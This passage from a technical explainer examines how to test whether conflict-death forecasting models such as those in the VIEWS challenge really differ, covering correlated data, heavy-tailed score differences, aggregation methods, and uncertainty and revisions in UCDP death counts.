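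Testing many models raises the risk of a false positive. If 20 models were exactly as good as a benchmark, and an evaluator ran an independent one-sided test at the 5% level on each, there would be a 64% chance that at least one appeared significantly better. Frederiksen and colleagues discuss a joint test, developed by White and Hansen, of whether any model beats the benchmark.

### Fewer observations than rows

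The six test years contain 943,920 cell-months, but treating each as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence. If $n$ differences have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent differences. The grid has 13,110 cells. With an average correlation of just 0.01, they are worth about 99 independent cells. Neighbouring cells are often correlated because one offensive can cross several of them.

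Successive months are also correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 between adjacent months and halves with each further month, 72 months provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. If it starts at 0.9 and falls by 10% with each further month, they provide about as much as four. The Diebold-Mariano formula accounts for this correlation, but evaluators must choose how many covariances to include. A common rule that Frederiksen and colleagues use in their simulations gives three for 72 months. That is probably too few for the VIEWS test, in which all 12 monthly forecasts for a year rely on data up to the same October. If a truce begins that November, all 12 can be wrong for the same reason.

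Overlapping forecast horizons create further duplicates. If a system forecasts the following 36 months each time it runs, and it runs monthly, it eventually forecasts each month 36 times, so one unexpected massacre affects 36 scores.

One remedy is block resampling. The evaluator draws countries at random with replacement, keeps all of each country's months together, and recomputes the average difference between the models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate margin of error. If wars cross borders, the evaluator needs larger blocks that each contain all the places involved in a conflict, while each peaceful country remains its own block. Country blocks built from grid cells are also imprecise at borders, because VIEWS assigns each cell to the country that covers the largest share of it, as Hegre and colleagues explain.

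Block resampling cannot make up for having too few wars in the data. With 190 countries, a given country is missing from about 37% of the resamples and appears at least twice in 26%. If Ethiopia accounts for most of the difference between two models, the margin of error mainly reflects how many times Ethiopia appears in each resample. Resampling countries also does not account for events that affect many countries in the same year.

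### What heavy tails do to an average

When the score differences have a finite variance, the error of their average shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. This changes if the differences have a tail exponent $a$ between 1 and 2. The largest of $n$ differences is then typically about $n^{1/a}$, which is large enough to dominate the error of the sum. Dividing by $n$ gives an error in the average proportional to

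$$n^{1/a-1}.$$

With an exponent of 1.5, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as much data.

Heavy tails also make the usual test unreliable. Frederiksen and colleagues simulated differences with a true average of zero, so a test at the 5% level should reject a zero average 5% of the time. In the version shown here, extreme positive values were nine times as common as extreme negative ones.

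| Tail exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Standard test rejects, 1,000 observations | Standard test rejects, 100,000 | Subsampling test rejects, 1,000 | Subsampling test rejects, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 4.3 times | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| 1.7 | 5.4 times | 11% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 18% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 35% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 71% | 71% | 50% | 15% |

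When extreme values were equally common in both directions, the standard test rejected between 3% and 8% of the time. The lopsided case is worse because most samples contain too few of the rare large values. Both the average and the estimated variance are then too low, so the wrong average looks precise.

Comparisons with an always-zero forecast are lopsided in this way. In the running example, the truthful forecaster loses one CRPS point in each quiet month and gains 199 in a month with a massacre, but 72 independent months have a 48% chance of including no massacre. If none occurs, all 72 score differences are the same, so the estimated variance is zero and the test favours the always-zero forecast with apparent certainty. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls a significant result in favour of the worse model a type III error.

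In this example, the expected difference in CRPS reaches twice its standard error after about 1,600 independent months. Under the binned log score this takes about 1,200 months, even though the truthful forecaster's skill is 18% under that score and 1% under CRPS. Giving more credit for a warning does not necessarily reduce the data needed by much, because the evidence under both scores comes from the massacres. On average, there are 16 massacres in 1,600 months and 12 in 1,200.

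For the subsampling test in the table, the evaluator computes the sum of the differences divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, first for all $n$ months and then for every run of about $1.5\sqrt{n}$ consecutive months. The test rejects equal accuracy if the statistic for all months falls outside the middle 95% of the statistics for the runs. It doesn't require an estimate of the tail exponent. But 72 months provide only 61 overlapping runs of 12 months, and the smallest sample in the table has 1,000 observations, so the test would be a rough guide at best for conflict forecasts.

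The choice of test can change the conclusion. Frederiksen and colleagues used quantile loss on 6,333 days to compare ten methods of forecasting the 5% quantile of daily changes in the Korean won's exchange rate. Under the standard test, one volatility model was significantly better than all nine others. The subsampling test could not reject the hypothesis that simple forecasts based on a moving window of past changes were as good as the complex models.

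### When paired differences are well behaved

The difference between two forecasts' scores is not always heavy-tailed, even when death counts are. For two fixed forecasts, the difference in CRPS is bounded however many people die. The difference in the 90% interval score is also bounded, and is at most 19 times the gap between the upper limits if both lower limits are zero. The binned log scores of two forecasts differ by at most 9.97 bits.

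Squared error has no such limit. For forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference is

$$(x_1-y)^2-(x_2-y)^2 = (x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2-2y),$$

which grows in proportion to the deaths $y$ and has the same tail exponent. If that exponent is 1.5, the difference has an infinite variance. If it is below 1, the difference has no finite mean, and Frederiksen and colleagues show that the usual statistic does not grow with the sample, so more data will not help the evaluator detect a difference.

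The bounds on the CRPS and the interval score depend on the forecasts. A model that repeats recent death tolls can forecast thousands of deaths, and the tail of its score differences can be as heavy as the tail of the deaths. This is why the last-value benchmark's single bad year dominates the test. Evaluators should publish the share of the total difference that comes from the largest country-year, because a share near 100% means the margin of error is unreliable.

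### Combining countries and years

Evaluators can combine the scores from different places in several ways, some of which give forecasters a reason to misreport.

| Method | Does it stay proper? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Yes | The largest wars dominate |
| Average with weights fixed in advance | Yes | The choice of weights is a judgement |
| Skill, computed from pooled averages | Not exactly, but the incentive to misreport usually fades in large samples | One extreme month can inflate the benchmark's score |
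| Skill, computed for each place or month and then averaged | No | Undefined if the benchmark's score is zero |
| Average rank per country | No | Ignores the size of the differences |
| Plain average with each conflict left out in turn | Yes, for places chosen in advance | Gives several results instead of one |

Averaging skill scores computed separately for each forecast can severely distort what forecasters report. Suppose a country is equally likely to have 10 or 1,000 deaths in a month, and the evaluator divides each forecast's CRPS by that of the always-zero forecast. That divisor equals the number of deaths, so the same error counts 100 times as much if 10 people die as if 1,000 do. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths instead of the true 50%.

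Ranks favour forecasts of zero in quiet countries, and 32 of the 80 countries that Mittermaier and colleagues ranked had no deaths in any of the six years.

Evaluators can check whether a model's lead depends on a single war by leaving out one conflict at a time. But if they rank the models without the deadliest war, they are selecting cases by outcome. A forecaster who expects this has less reason to report a small risk of catastrophe.

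### UCDP's three estimates

Even a perfect test would compare the forecasts with recorded deaths, which can differ greatly from actual deaths. UCDP's codebook for its monthly data defines the low estimate as the most conservative figure in the sources, the best estimate as the most reliable, and the high estimate as the highest reliable one. The codebook describes the three as an uncertainty interval, but *The underreported death toll of wars* warns that the low and high figures are not confidence bounds. For 76% of events, UCDP has only one estimate from a trusted source, and all three figures are the same. In about 1% of events, the high estimate is lower than the best estimate because the coders subtract deaths they have already recorded elsewhere.

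The coders base some figures on vague wording in news reports, entering 3 for "many" deaths and 24 for "dozens".

Dates and places can be vague too. Each record in UCDP's data interface has start and end dates, codes for the precision of the date and place, and a single grid cell. When a source gives only a total for a longer period or a wider area, the coders create a summary event. The largest event in Ethiopia in 2020–2022 has 75,340 deaths. A forecaster could predict the course of such a war correctly and still score badly because the coders assigned the deaths to a different cell or month.

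### One cell-month in 2021

The always-zero scores show how much can depend on one entry. This forecast's error equals the recorded toll, so in 2021 the average toll per cell-month was 0.9398 and the average squared toll was 81,844.9. If $M$ is the largest toll, the sum of the squared tolls is at most $M$ times the sum of the tolls, so

$$M \ge \frac{81{,}844.9}{0.9398} \approx 87{,}000.$$

The square of $M$ also cannot exceed the sum of all the squares. With 157,320 cell-months,

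$$M \le \sqrt{157{,}320 \times 81{,}844.9} \approx 113{,}000.$$

One cell-month, almost certainly in Ethiopia, therefore held between 59% and 77% of the roughly 148,000 deaths recorded in the region that year. Without it, the always-zero forecast's CRPS for 2021 would fall from 0.94 to between 0.22 and 0.39. The war in Tigray began in November 2020, and if the coders had dated these deaths to that year, between 0.55 and 0.72 points would have moved from the forecast's 2021 score to its 2020 score. The main model beat the always-zero forecast by only 0.015 in 2021.

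The decision would have affected the ranking for 2021 much less, because both forecasts missed nearly all of these deaths. It matters more for later forecasts that use the toll as an input. The effect also depends on the metric. If the coders had spread the deaths evenly over ten otherwise quiet cells and 12 months, the always-zero forecast's CRPS would be the same, but its binned log score would rise from 0.119 to 0.126.

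### Revisions

UCDP publishes preliminary Candidate data every month and a final release each year. For the true-future forecasts, the VIEWS teams had final data through the end of 2023 and Candidate data for January to April 2024. The 12-month benchmark therefore combined eight months of final counts with four months of preliminary counts. Early rankings for the true future also rely on preliminary counts, so a small lead could disappear when the final data arrive.

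Even a final release can change substantially. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg, 2023) reported 120,000 deaths worldwide from all organised violence in 2021. The VIEWS scores use a later release, in which the always-zero forecast's average error of 87.34 over about 2,300 country-months implies about 200,000 deaths in 2021 from state-based conflict alone. The revision of at least 80,000 deaths is about as large as the largest cell-month, so one addition may account for most of it.

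UCDP warned in Uppsala University's *Number of deaths in armed conflicts has doubled* (2023) that its 2022 figures for Ethiopia and Ukraine were low and likely to change significantly. The retrospective VIEWS forecasts could use revised counts that nobody had at the time, which may make the models look better than they would have been in real use. Evaluators should store the data release with each forecast and score, and repeat the ranking when UCDP revises its counts.

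### Scoring against uncertain counts

Many deaths never enter the data. *The underreported death toll of wars* reviews several studies of the problem. For Afghanistan, Nils Weidmann found that only 53% of events overlapped between UCDP's data and US military records, and that international news covered 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in 2008. For Colombia, Guzmán and colleagues estimated that up to 30% of killings of trade unionists went unreported.

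The researchers surveyed 13 UCDP coders to measure the uncertainty about events that UCDP did record. For each of several recorded tolls, the coders judged how likely the true number was to fall in various ranges. The researchers then fitted a distribution that gives extra probability to the recorded toll itself. By their published formula, an event with 10 recorded deaths has an expected true toll of about 15, and one with 100 has about 131. The coders expected slight over-reporting above roughly 23,000 recorded deaths. For Syria in 2020–2022, the estimated total was almost 60% higher than the recorded one. For Ethiopia, the two totals were close, but there was about a 10% chance that the recorded total was at least 10,000 too low and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

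An evaluator can draw many plausible tolls from this distribution, score the forecast against each and average the results. If the distribution is right, the average score is proper for forecasts of actual deaths. Suppose UCDP records an event with 100 deaths, and one forecaster was certain of 100 and another of 130. Their CRPS values are 0 and 30 against the recorded figure but 31.5 and 33.2 against the coders' distribution, so the first forecaster's lead shrinks from 30 to 1.7. The effect on the binned log score can be even larger. The second forecaster gets the worst possible score against the recorded figure, although the coders' distribution gives a 52% chance that the true toll was in her bin, 101 to 250.

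Alternatively, the evaluator can add the expected reporting error to the forecast and score the result against UCDP's best estimate. This suits a model that predicts actual deaths when the target is the recorded number, as in a contest like VIEWS. A model trained on UCDP data already predicts recorded deaths, so it doesn't need this adjustment.

Both methods depend on how reporting errors are related. For the Syrian and Ethiopian totals, the researchers drew each event's error independently, so errors in many small events largely cancelled out. If a government hides its losses throughout a war, the errors are all undercounts and don't cancel out, so the total is more uncertain than the simulation shows. An evaluator could instead draw one shared error for each war, rank the models again for each draw, and report how often each model comes first.
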